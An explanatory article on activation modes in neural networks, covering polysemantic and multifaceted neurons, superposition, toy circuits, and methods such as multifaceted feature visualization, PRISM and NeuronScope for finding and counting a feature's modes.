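# Activation modes: when several different input patterns drive the same feature in a neural network

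## What is an activation mode of a feature?

An activation mode of a feature in a neural network is one of the distinct kinds of input pattern, or of upstream computation, that switch the feature on. The standard example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The neuron fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about synthesising images that excite chosen parts of a network, showed it responding to two types of animal face and to car bodies. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) ruled out the possibility that the neuron detects some visual property shared by cats and cars. Images optimised to excite it contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle common element. A high value of 4e:55 therefore means that the input contains a cat face, a car front or cat legs,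 but the value alone isn't enough to tell which.

### A worked unit

A network like InceptionV1 passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of units (also called neurons or channels), and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before. It multiplies every incoming activation by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinearity. In InceptionV1 the nonlinearity is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums alone:

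activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

*Zoom In* defines a feature in its glossary as any scalar function of the input, meaning something inside the network that yields a single number for each image. Individual units are features in this sense, and so are directions, which are weighted combinations of the units in a layer. Layers before a unit are upstream of it, and layers after it are downstream.

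Now take a toy version of 4e:55, with five upstream units and a bias of −1.

| Upstream unit | Weight | Cat input | Car input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat eyes | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Whiskers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Headlights | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Grille | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Generic edge | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Output** | | **2.2** | **2.2** |

The sum is 2 + 1 + 0.2 − 1 = 2.2 for the cat and 1 + 2 + 0.2 − 1 = 2.2 for the car, and ReLU leaves both values unchanged. In the previous layer, the two inputs activate different units, except for the edge unit, which responds to both. The addition discards that difference, so a downstream unit that receives only the 2.2 cannot recover it.

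### Four ways to define a mode

Most people would say that this unit has two modes. The literature has at least four ways to define a mode precisely, under names such as "facets", "cases" and "concepts", and they give different results for less clear-cut units.

The oldest of the four definitions groups the images or texts that excite the feature most by resemblance and counts each group as a mode. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, did this for the "grocery store" output unit of an image classifier. They found rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and the shop's facade seen from the car park. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. It treats the texts that strongly excite a neuron as a mixture of K subsets, one per concept, and uses the term "semantic modes". The measure of resemblance has to be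 based on something other than the feature's own value. Nguyen and colleagues used the activations of a late layer, while *NeuronScope* compares short verbal descriptions of what the texts have in common.

A second definition groups inputs by which upstream units caused the activation. Researchers record how much every upstream unit added to the sum for each strongly activating input, then cluster the records. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku et al., 2024) and *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele et al., 2026) both do this on vision networks. In the toy unit, the cat's 2.2 comes almost entirely from eyes and whiskers and the car's from headlights and grille, so the records fall into two groups. The approach assumes, as *DUNE* states explicitly, that different concepts activate the same unit through different upstream circuits (a circuit is a subgraph of features and the weights between them).

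*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) defines a mode by the feature's value alone. The paper takes texts with known labels, such as news stories sorted into world, sports, business and technology, and plots each neuron's activations separately for each label. The values for one label tend to form a bell curve around their mean, and for the neurons most relevant to a label, the curves for different labels often overlap little. A mode is then the band of values within some number of standard deviations of a label's mean.

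The last definition relies on optimisation. An optimiser starts from an image and adjusts its pixels step by step to raise the feature's value. If different starting images lead to different final images, each final image is a mode. A plain run generally produces a single example, so *Feature Visualization* added a term that rewards a batch of images for differing from one another. With that term, optimising for 4e:55 produced images of cats, foxes and cars.

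### Where the definitions disagree

The toy unit shows a problem with the value-range definition, which makes the number of modes depend on how strongly each kind of input drives the feature. Cat and car both give 2.2, so there is one band and hence one mode. Weakening the car input to (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) lowers its output to 1.0 and creates a second band, although the weights have not changed and the same two kinds of object still excite the unit. Haider and colleagues report both cases in GPT-2, where one polysemantic neuron keeps its concepts partly separate by value and another has completely overlapping distributions. Early layers generally show heavy overlap, with clearer separation from about layers 5 and 6 onward.

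Their statistical tests do not support the general claim either. The tests show that almost every neuron's values for a given label are close to normally distributed, but they do not measure how far apart the distributions for different labels are. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025) assumes overlap from the start. It describes a neuron as a space whose category dimensions, inherited from neurons in the previous layer, are not at right angles, and it places the neuron's most important zone where those dimensions intersect. Value ranges seem useful for describing some neurons, but they seem a poor way to define a mode.

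Optimisation has a different problem, which is that the number of optima depends partly on how researchers constrain the search. Suppose we could set each of the toy unit's five upstream activations to any value between 0 and 1. Every weight is positive, so the output is highest, at 3.2, when all five are fully on. This single optimum corresponds to an image that combines eyes, whiskers, headlights and a grille. A weighted sum of freely adjustable inputs has no second peak. Separate optima appear only because the layers between the pixels and the unit are nonlinear and because researchers restrict the search to images that look natural.

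Nguyen and colleagues seeded the optimisation with averages of different groups of images, hoping to get one picture per group. This often worked for the output units. For some hidden units, though, starting images as different as a white photocopier and a truck converged on the same picture, seemingly of a yellow dog, so optimisation gave one mode where grouping the inputs gave two. In another case, images of stuffed or cut-open peppers turned into whole peppers. The network may never have linked stuffing with the category, or whole peppers may be common enough that the optimisation reaches them even from very different starting images. The experiment could not distinguish these explanations. Optimisation can also make the opposite error and suggest too many modes. *Feature Visualization* warns that the pressure towards diversity can make unrelated details, such as eyes, appear in the images.

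How similar two inputs look doesn't determine whether they activate a feature for the same reason. Dreyer and colleagues examined a neuron, number 1028, that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of its top images also contain aeroplanes or boats. An earlier method compares images by the activations of the whole layer, which reflect everything in the picture, so it can separate the aeroplane images from the boat images. The causal definition is better in this case. It compares the images by the upstream contributions to the neuron, which places them closer together because the aeroplanes and boats have little to do with why it fired.

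Clustering a unit's records of contributions from the previous layer can miss modes. For example, a unit in the next layer might take all its input from 4e:55. Cats and cars both excite it, so it has at least two modes if modes are defined by inputs. But each record has a single entry, from 4e:55, which is the same in kind for cats and cars, so clustering the records gives one mode. The difference lies one layer further back, and PURE and DUNE both stop at the layer immediately upstream.

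In language, "the same input pattern" can mean the same word form or the same meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) considers a neuron that fires both for "bank" the lender and for "bank" the riverside. Its inputs form one group when sorted by word form but two when sorted by meaning, and standard measures would score it as mixing unrelated concepts. To find out which matters more, Ait Hou and Hwa measured how much activations overlapped between sentences that shared a word but not a meaning, and between sentences that shared a meaning but not a word. Sharing the word produced more overlap in all nine language models they tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Among neurons that the usual scores flag as polysemantic, about 57% of the activating pairs shared a word form. That figure covers only inputs containing ambiguous words, so it doesn't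 estimate how inflated the scores are overall. Still, a fair number of neurons that appear to have two modes may have only one, which is a response to a particular spelling.

The contribution-based definition comes closest to explaining what made a feature fire on a particular input, because it describes the computation and needs no human labels. When people name a mode, they usually have a group of inputs in mind, and it is hard to describe the clusters in words without some grouping of this kind.

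### How many modes a feature has depends on the data

In a still simpler version of the toy unit, each of the first four upstream units is either 0 or 1, and the edge unit is held at 0. One active upstream unit gives an output of 1 − 1 = 0, while any two give 2 − 1 = 1, so the toy unit fires. Four units make six pairs, and each pair is a minimal combination, meaning that turning off either member returns the output to 0.

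Two of the six modes, eyes with whiskers and headlights with grille, are familiar. The other four mix cat and car parts, such as eyes with headlights or whiskers with grille. Perhaps only the first two ever occur on their own in real photographs. In that case, an ordinary collection of images would show two of the six modes the weights allow, and a collection without cars would show one, though the unit is the same. Bağcı and colleagues make the same point about their own method, where the user's choice of dataset determines which concepts the method can extract.

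Multiple activation modes can mislead careful researchers. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes neuron 221 in the last layer of the language model BERT. On questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. On passages from Wikipedia, they began with dates and reported events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. On a corpus of novels, they described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Anyone who looked at only one of these datasets would have wrongly concluded that the neuron had a single mode. Across four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

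That figure of 2.5 is not a reliable count of a BERT neuron's modes, because some of the patterns reflect the datasets more than the neuron. Random directions in the model's activation space showed the same illusion, and a simple classifier could tell from a sentence's activations which dataset it came from. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, and sentences near each other in that space are similar regardless of the neuron, so the top sentences from any one dataset will tend to look alike.

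The number of examples matters as well as their source. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) asked a vision-language model whether the images that most strongly activate a unit share one coherent feature. The share of units judged to have a single feature fell as the number of images rose from 2 to 50, and began to level off at around 20 images. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) ranks the units of an image network by how cleanly their top image patches split into clusters. Rankings based on 40 patches correlated at only about 0.42 with rankings based on 50. Most of the units that split at all split best into two or three clusters, but the search tried only two to five, so it could not have returned a single cluster.

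Liu and colleagues find an average of about 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. They used the same procedure for all three, so the gap may well reflect something about the models. The absolute numbers are harder to interpret because a finer or coarser clustering would change them. Nguyen and colleagues set their number of groups to ten by hand and called automatically identifying the true number an open question. There is probably no true number independent of the dataset and the chosen level of detail.

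### Multifaceted and polysemantic features

A feature can have several modes and still represent a single concept. A bell pepper detector should fire for red and green peppers, whole or sliced. The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a multifaceted feature as one that responds to several different cases, and a polysemantic feature as a multifaceted feature whose cases are unrelated. The cat-and-car neuron is polysemantic. A unit that fires for dog heads facing either left or right is multifaceted but not polysemantic, and *Zoom In* counts it among the "real" multifaceted features. *Zoom In* uses "pure" as the opposite of polysemantic, for a feature that responds to only one latent variable, though "monosemantic" is now the more common word.

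Whether a unit is polysemantic or multifaceted depends on what its modes mean, not on the numbers. If the toy unit's headlights and grille were relabelled "dog eyes" and "dog snout", with every number in the table unchanged, the polysemantic unit would become a multifaceted detector of pets. People can also reasonably disagree about where to draw the line. Dravid and colleagues note that a unit that responds to cats and dogs has one concept at the level of mammals and two at the level of species. Nguyen and colleagues found an ambiguous case in a hidden unit whose synthesised image seemed to blend a turtle with a scuba diver. Its top images included turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks. The unit could be a mix of separate detectors or a single detector for "something underwater", and two further methods of tracing which pixels mattered did not settle the question.

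Circuits are hardest to trace when a feature's modes are unrelated. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider individually. A weight from the pet detector to a downstream "animal" unit makes sense whichever pet is in the picture. The same weight from the cat-and-car unit makes sense for cats but looks like a mistake for cars.

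### Why it matters which mode is active

A network can often tolerate this ambiguity because its later layers take input from many units at once. Olah and colleagues observe that when a layer's dog detectors also respond to cars, later layers can still recover the dog feature accurately as long as dogs and cars do not appear together. The ambiguity causes problems for people who want to use one feature by itself to explain a decision, monitor the network or change its behaviour.

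The problem is clearest when researchers try to change a model's behaviour. Haider and colleagues listed, for each category of text, the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that mattered most. On a set of film reviews with two categories, the two lists overlapped by more than 60%. Silencing the neurons for one category therefore damages performance on others. When the researchers intervened only within the band of values typical of the target category, which is an imperfect guess at the active mode, the unwanted damage shrank by up to 25 percentage points.

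A feature can respond to the intended pattern in one input and a spurious pattern in another, even when the two patterns are closely associated in the world. For example, the "hummingbird" output of an image classifier is itself a feature, and *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) documents that one of its modes is the bird feeder. The classifier consistently labels photographs of a feeder without a hummingbird as "hummingbird". It does this even for some photographs that show bees on the feeder, although "bee" is one of its categories. In an ordinary photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder, either mode produces the correct label, so a high score on a test set full of such photographs would not show which mode was responsible.

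## Why do networks learn features with several modes?

Networks learn features with several modes for two main reasons, invariance and economy. Invariance means responding the same way to differences that don't matter for the task. For example, a network that classifies dog breeds benefits from a unit that activates whether the dog's head faces left or right, and later layers can use that unit's value directly. Invariance doesn't explain why one unit would respond to both cats and cars. The usual explanation is economy: the network has more features to represent than it has units, so some features share a unit, and later layers have to use other units to tell them apart.

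### Invariance

The simplest example of invariance is in the first two layers of InceptionV1. Many first-layer units are Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at one angle with one particular side dark. They almost always come in pairs with opposite weights, so if one computes g on a patch of the image, its partner computes −g. After the ReLU, one fires only when (say) the left side is dark, and the other only when the right side is. A "complex Gabor" unit in the second layer adds the two:

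ReLU(g) + ReLU(−g) = |g|

This value is high for an edge at that angle, whichever side is dark. A later unit that detects the outline of an object needs information about the edge, but not about the lighting.

Olah and colleagues traced a larger version of this arrangement across four layers of the same network. InceptionV1 has to distinguish about a hundred breeds of dog, and many of its units respond to parts of dogs. Over three layers, it has two mirrored pathways, with matching units for heads that face left and heads that face right. The two pathways inhibit each other through negative weights at each step. Some later units take positive input from both pathways and respond to a head in either orientation. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

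In a simplified model of the inhibition, L and R are the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and each pathway subtracts the other's evidence at full strength before the ReLU. The final unit then computes ReLU(L − R) + ReLU(R − L).

| Left evidence | Right evidence | Plain sum | Sum after inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

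A plain sum gives the same value for a clear left-facing head as for weak evidence of both orientations. With inhibition, the unit fires only when the evidence clearly favors one orientation, so Olah and colleagues say the circuit has some properties of an exclusive or (XOR). They were surprised that training had found it, because a unit that responded to any mix of eyes, fur and snout would have been much simpler. The real circuit is less tidy than the toy version, because some connections bypass both pathways and carry parts of heads directly to the later detectors. Olah and colleagues left testing the circuit by editing its weights to later work.

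### One weighted sum can be an OR or an AND

A union over cases is an OR. Whether a unit computes an OR or an AND can depend on its threshold alone. Consider a unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1:

activation = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − t)

The unit computes an OR at a threshold of t = 0, where either input makes it fire, and an AND at t = 1, where it fires only if both inputs are on. With ten inputs of weight 1, a threshold of 0 gives ten modes of one input each, and a threshold of 1 gives 45 modes of two inputs each. A threshold of 9 leaves one mode, with all ten inputs on.

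In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on logical formulas and found strong evidence of this kind of arithmetic. They call it "soft" Boolean logic because the inputs and the threshold are real numbers, with the threshold set according to the size of the inputs.

This softness makes weak activations hard to interpret. Suppose the two inputs range from 0 to 1. At t = 1, the output reaches its maximum of 1 only if both inputs are fully on. An output of 0.2 could come from 0.6 and 0.6, 1.0 and 0.2, or any other pair that adds to 1.2. At t = 0 the ambiguity extends to higher values, since an output of 0.8 could come from one fairly strong input or two weak ones. We should therefore expect strong activations of an AND-like unit to come mostly from complete patterns, and weak ones to include many mixtures of fragments.

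A single unit can't always exclude the mixtures, whatever its weights. Suppose we want the cat-and-car unit to fire for eyes with whiskers and for headlights with a grille, but not for eyes with headlights or for whiskers with a grille. If the four weights are e, w, h and g and the threshold is t, firing for the two real patterns requires e + w > t and h + g > t, so the weights must add up to more than 2t. Not firing for the two mixtures requires e + h ≤ t and w + g ≤ t, so the weights must also add up to at most 2t, which is a contradiction. A network can avoid this problem by computing each pattern in a separate unit and taking the OR one layer later, which is roughly how the dog-head circuit works.

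### Economy

The best-known example of economy also comes from InceptionV1. A unit in layer mixed4c, in the middle to later part of the network, detects cars from windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, Olah and colleagues found the car feature spread over a number of units that mainly detect dogs, rather than in a unit of its own. They named this superposition.

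In this example, the network had already separated car detection from dog detection one layer earlier, so the mixing can't be explained by the two being too intertwined to separate. The example doesn't show that a shortage of units caused the mixing, though Olah and colleagues believe it did.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether a shortage could have this effect. They generated artificial inputs with n features. Each feature was zero with probability S (its sparsity) and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network had to compress the n values into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct the originals:

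h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimised the squared error, weighted by the importance of each feature. With five features, two dimensions and dense inputs, the network kept only the two most important features. When the features were sparse, it stored more than two, with some interference between them.

The smallest case, with two features and one dimension, shows why. The network could keep x₁ and drop x₂, or it could store both as h = x₁ − x₂ and read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only one feature is active, the shared dimension recovers it exactly, because the ReLU sets the other output to zero. If both are active, they partly cancel, so 0.8 and 0.5 come back as 0.3 and 0.

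Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is active, and suppose the two features are independent and equally important. Dropping x₂ and always outputting zero for it gives an average squared error of p/3. Sharing causes error only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². The average error in those cases is 1/3, so the overall average is p²/3. If each feature is active 1% of the time, sharing gives a hundredth of the error that dropping x₂ does. Dropping x₂ does somewhat better if the network outputs the feature's mean instead of zero, and it then beats sharing once p exceeds 4/7. Elhage and colleagues also found a sharp switch between the two strategies in trained models, at a point that depended on sparsity and relative importance.

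If the two features never occur together, sharing does no harm, however common each of them is. Consistent with this, Elhage and colleagues found that mutually exclusive features tended to interfere, while features that occur together tended to get separate directions when there was room. Cats and cars fit this pattern, as do dogs and cars, since they have little in common and seldom fill the same part of a photograph.

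In this example the sign of h shows which feature is active, so the shared number isn't ambiguous in the way that 4e:55 is. A ReLU unit can't output negative values, so Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, using ten features and five neurons. As sparsity rose, neurons went from carrying one feature each to carrying several, and each feature came to correspond to a set of neurons.

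Sets of neurons can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose there are four neurons and six features, and each feature activates a different pair of neurons. Every neuron then has three modes, and its value alone can't distinguish them. A downstream unit that computes the AND of one pair still responds to exactly one feature, provided that only one feature is active. If the feature for neurons 1 and 2 occurs together with the feature for neurons 3 and 4, all four neurons fire, and the downstream units for all six features respond. Adler and colleagues found codes of this general kind in the weights of their small trained networks.

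A shortage of neurons doesn't always make features share them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. With squared error, the network handled half of the features and ignored the rest. When the researchers raised the error to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors much more heavily, the network learned a shared code in which each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron carried ten to twelve features.

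Economy can bring related features together as well as unrelated ones, so related modes are not necessarily a sign of invariance. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compress lists of which words, out of a vocabulary of 10,000, appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Because real words are correlated, the network gave related words overlapping directions. This made the interference between them useful, since the presence of "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". Words formed clusters by meaning when the network had only 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers penalised large weights.

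### Polysemantic units without superposition

Superposition requires more features than dimensions, but a unit can respond to unrelated things even in a layer with more dimensions than features. This could happen in at least three ways.

The features may have separate directions that don't line up with the units. Suppose two units encode features a and b as (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Both units respond to both features, yet a rotation recovers a and b exactly. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of which neurons in language models carry which concepts, suggests that we should expect this wherever nothing in the architecture favours individual units.

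In such a layer, aligning features with individual units does not reduce the training loss. A ReLU encourages this alignment because it acts on each unit separately, but the pressure is weak for sparse features, since mixing two of them increases the loss only when both are present.

Sometimes a feature has several modes because the natural quantity for the task combines several inputs. A network can multiply x by y by approximating (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracting the second from the first. A unit that helps to compute (x + y)² fires when either x or y is large, and may look polysemantic to someone who tests x and y separately. The activation of a unit that tracked entropy would rise when a gas warmed up and also when two gases mixed. A researcher who didn't know thermodynamics might count these as two unrelated modes.

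A unit's response may also look like a mixture because the network represents the concept as a nonlinear combination of units rather than as a direction. In InceptionV1, scaling up all the activations of one layer changes what later layers compute, which wouldn't happen if only their direction mattered.

In the third route, the units don't represent meaningful features. Ten on/off units can label 1,024 memorised items by giving each item its own binary number, so each unit is on for an arbitrary half of the items. The known mathematical constructions of this kind need implausibly precise weights, so they probably don't describe trained networks closely, but something similar could happen where a network memorises a lot of unstructured data.

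Features can also come to share a neuron by chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* describes how random initial weights can assign two features to one neuron, even when there are plenty of neurons, and how training then strengthens the overlap. With n features and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1/m chance of starting out strongest on the same neuron. Roughly half of these collisions survive training, leaving about n²/(4m) shared neurons. For 256 features, this gives 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. Simulations across this range agreed well with the formula. However, each simulated input contained only one feature, so sharing did no harm. More realistic inputs might break up more of the collisions.

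If the sharing arose by chance, a wider layer or a training method that discourages sharing could remove it without losing any features. But that training method would force the network to drop some features if scarcity caused the sharing.

### Which origin dominates in language models?

Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how much each origin contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls superposition in large language models only a hypothesis. The review notes that dictionary learning, which rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions, can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, though researchers often cite its success as evidence for superposition.

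Some of the better evidence for economy concerns rare, specific features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for detectors of 1,500 two-word phrases. They compared a model's own neurons with transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that imitate a layer using a large dictionary of sparse features. For each phrase, they took the best-matching feature and checked whether it fired on the phrase in the text that activated it most strongly. Transcoder features did so for 75.6% of phrases and neurons for almost none. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, whose design gives it many more neurons, neurons did so for 20.1%. We would expect this if a shortage of neurons forces rare features to share them, but the models differ in other ways, and having more neurons would also make features less likely to share one by chance.

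Other results suggest that neurons are less mixed than the standard account implies. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement. This is hard to reconcile with thoroughly entangled neurons, but the neurons could still have several modes, because a narrow set of test sentences may activate only one mode of each.

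Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest that the disagreement is partly about which activations to count. They used an automated test of how easily texts that activate one feature can be distinguished from texts that activate another. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the texts came from the strongest activations, but neurons' scores fell noticeably more when the texts came from the full range. This fits the threshold arithmetic, which predicts that complete patterns produce the strongest activations and mixtures produce weaker ones.

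Shabalin and Piotrowski also found a case that looks like a shared code. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 activated, but no dedicated "red" neuron did. Combining two to four neurons gave a clean "red" feature. They treat this single case as preliminary evidence of real polysemanticity.

Some neurons in language models respond to several patterns for more mundane reasons. Many recent models use gated neurons, which pass one weighted sum of the input through a nonlinearity and multiply the result by a second weighted sum. Such a neuron is strongly positive for one input direction and strongly negative for another, nearly unrelated one. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two features, one for each sign of its activation. Other neurons respond to several meanings because those meanings share a spelling. When Ait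 Hou and Hwa adjusted a standard polysemanticity score to account for neurons that respond to a word regardless of its meaning, about 10% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 lost the label. They consider this a conservative lower bound, but it leaves most of the flagged neurons unexplained.

Economy probably accounts for some of the remainder, especially for rare features, but its share is unknown. Showing that a layer holds more recoverable features than it has neurons would establish superposition there, but not that the model uses those features. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Hänni and co-authors that a suitable untrained, random layer allows a linear readout of the AND of every pair of its inputs.

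## How are the modes of a feature found and counted?

Most methods for finding a feature's modes start with the inputs that activate it strongly. Researchers represent each input as a list of numbers, group similar lists, and describe or picture each group. They count each group as one mode. The count can change depending on which inputs they use, how they represent them, and how many groups they choose to form, even though the feature stays the same.

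### Multifaceted feature visualization

An early systematic method came from work on image classifiers. Because different random starting images usually led the optimiser to the same final picture, Nguyen and colleagues used clustering to find more varied starting points. Their network was a variant of AlexNet, a well-known classifier. For an output unit such as "bell pepper", the algorithm has six steps:

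1. Take the roughly 1,300 training images of the class and record the activations of a late layer's 4,096 units for each one.
2. Compress each list of 4,096 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the images vary most.
3. Place the images on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a technique that tries to keep similar images next to each other.
4. Divide the map into k = 10 groups with k-means, which finds k centres and assigns each image to the nearest.
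5. Average the 15 images closest to each centre, pixel by pixel.
6. Starting from each average, adjust the pixels to raise the unit's activation, while penalising unnatural-looking images.

For the bell pepper unit, the ten pictures included a single red pepper on a white background, green peppers on the plant, and peppers on a cutting board. Averages of 15 images worked better as starting points than single images or averages of 50 or more.

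A hidden unit has no class, so Nguyen and colleagues took the 1,000 images that activated it most strongly from a set of 50,000 validation images. They then clustered these images by the activations of the unit's layer. In the first two layers, the facets were hard to tell apart. From the third layer on, they differed first in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and finally in the type of scene, such as a close-up of an ostrich's face and a distant pair of ostriches.

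Nguyen and colleagues concluded that higher-level neurons are more multifaceted. They judged this by looking at the pictures, because the algorithm can't measure it. It takes k as an input and gives every unit k groups, whether or not the groups differ. The t-SNE map isn't much help either, because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods much better than distances, so a visible gap between two groups of images may not correspond to a gap in the layer's activations. *Feature Visualization* later described the approach as having had "limited success".

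### PRISM

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues apply a similar procedure to language models. They run a large web corpus through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and average the feature's activation over each excerpt. They then take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly across the top 1%. A separate embedding model converts each excerpt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and k-means sorts the lists into five groups. The researchers give Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 most activating excerpts from each group, with the most active tokens marked, and it generates a description of what the excerpts have in common.

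PRISM always produces five descriptions, so it measures polysemanticity by how much they differ. Kopf and colleagues embed the descriptions and average the similarity of all ten pairs. A low average suggests that the feature is polysemantic. One co-author also labelled the clusters for six features without seeing Gemini's descriptions. The resulting ratings correlated highly with the automatic score, though this was a small test.

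Different descriptions can refer to the same mode. OpenAI had listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, whereas PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. A sentence such as "I waited an hour" fits all three descriptions, so they may not refer to separate modes.

To test a description, Kopf and colleagues had Gemini write ten texts that matched it, then compared how strongly the feature activated on those texts and on 1,000 unrelated ones. Their main measure is the AUC, the chance that a matching text activates the feature more than an unrelated one does. A useless description should score about 0.5. They tested about 60 features in each of four models. The features were neurons in two of the models and came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the other two. SAEs are auxiliary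 networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

| Features | Best of five descriptions | Average of five | Single description from an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

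The "best of five" column overstates PRISM's performance, because the test that scores the descriptions also picks the winner. As a control, Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions written for other neurons. The average score was 0.52, but the best of five still reached 0.65. The real descriptions scored 0.85, which is a clear improvement of 0.20 over the control but much smaller than the 0.35 gap between 0.5 and 0.85.

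For counting modes, the other four descriptions are more informative than the best one. They average 0.60 for GPT-2 XL neurons, compared with 0.49 in the control, so some of them seem to capture something real. For Llama's neurons they average 0.47, which is no better than the control and gives little support for more than one mode per neuron.

This matters because Llama's neurons looked the most polysemantic on the similarity measure, with descriptions that were often nearly as dissimilar as sets drawn at random. Kopf and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Llama's descriptions are more diverse. However, most of Llama's descriptions failed to predict what activates the neuron, and five wrong descriptions would also differ from one another.

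Kopf and colleagues also conclude that neurons are easier to describe reliably than SAE features, but their main measure may exaggerate the difference. The published formula counts a pair of texts only if the average activation is strictly higher on the matching text, so a tie counts as a loss. Neurons in these models almost never average exactly zero over a text, but an SAE feature can easily do so because it is zero on most tokens. If a feature averaged zero on 40% of both kinds of text, 16% of the pairs would tie and a useless description would score 0.42 instead of 0.5.

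Their second measure, the difference in mean activation relative to the spread, gives the opposite result. The best descriptions scored 6.0 and 5.3 for the two sets of SAE features, and 3.0 and 1.2 for the two sets of neurons, though scores varied enormously between features. Gemma's SAE features also had the most similar descriptions of all. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of SAE features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, reports a manual inspection of 50 random neurons and 50 random SAE features. The neurons were significantly less interpretable and typically activated in several unrelated contexts. PRISM's scores are therefore weak evidence that neurons have fewer modes than SAE features.

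### NeuronScope

Liu and colleagues designed NeuronScope so that the number of modes could vary from neuron to neuron. GPT-4o reads the texts that activate a neuron most and writes broad descriptions that cover every plausible trigger. It then splits these into single conditions, each a sentence of the form "This neuron activates when…". An embedding model converts the conditions into lists of numbers, and the HDBSCAN algorithm groups the tightly packed ones. The condition nearest the centre of each group becomes the description of one mode. Finally, GPT-4o rewrites each description for up to five rounds, producing eight candidates per round, and the program keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations.

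A fine-tuned Llama model predicts the feature's activations from the description alone, on texts that were not used to write it. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Depending on the layer, it was 0.39 to 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.55 to 0.66 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.56 to 0.59 for Qwen3-4B. The rewriting stage added roughly 0.05 to 0.10. The scores may be slightly too high, since the rewriting stage also uses scores on held-out texts to choose between candidates.

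This feedback doesn't change the number of modes, because NeuronScope forms the groups before it starts rewriting. The count therefore depends on how GPT-4o phrased its first descriptions. Liu and colleagues set HDBSCAN's minimum group size to two, so two paraphrases of one condition are enough to make a mode. HDBSCAN would normally discard a real mode that GPT-4o mentioned only once.

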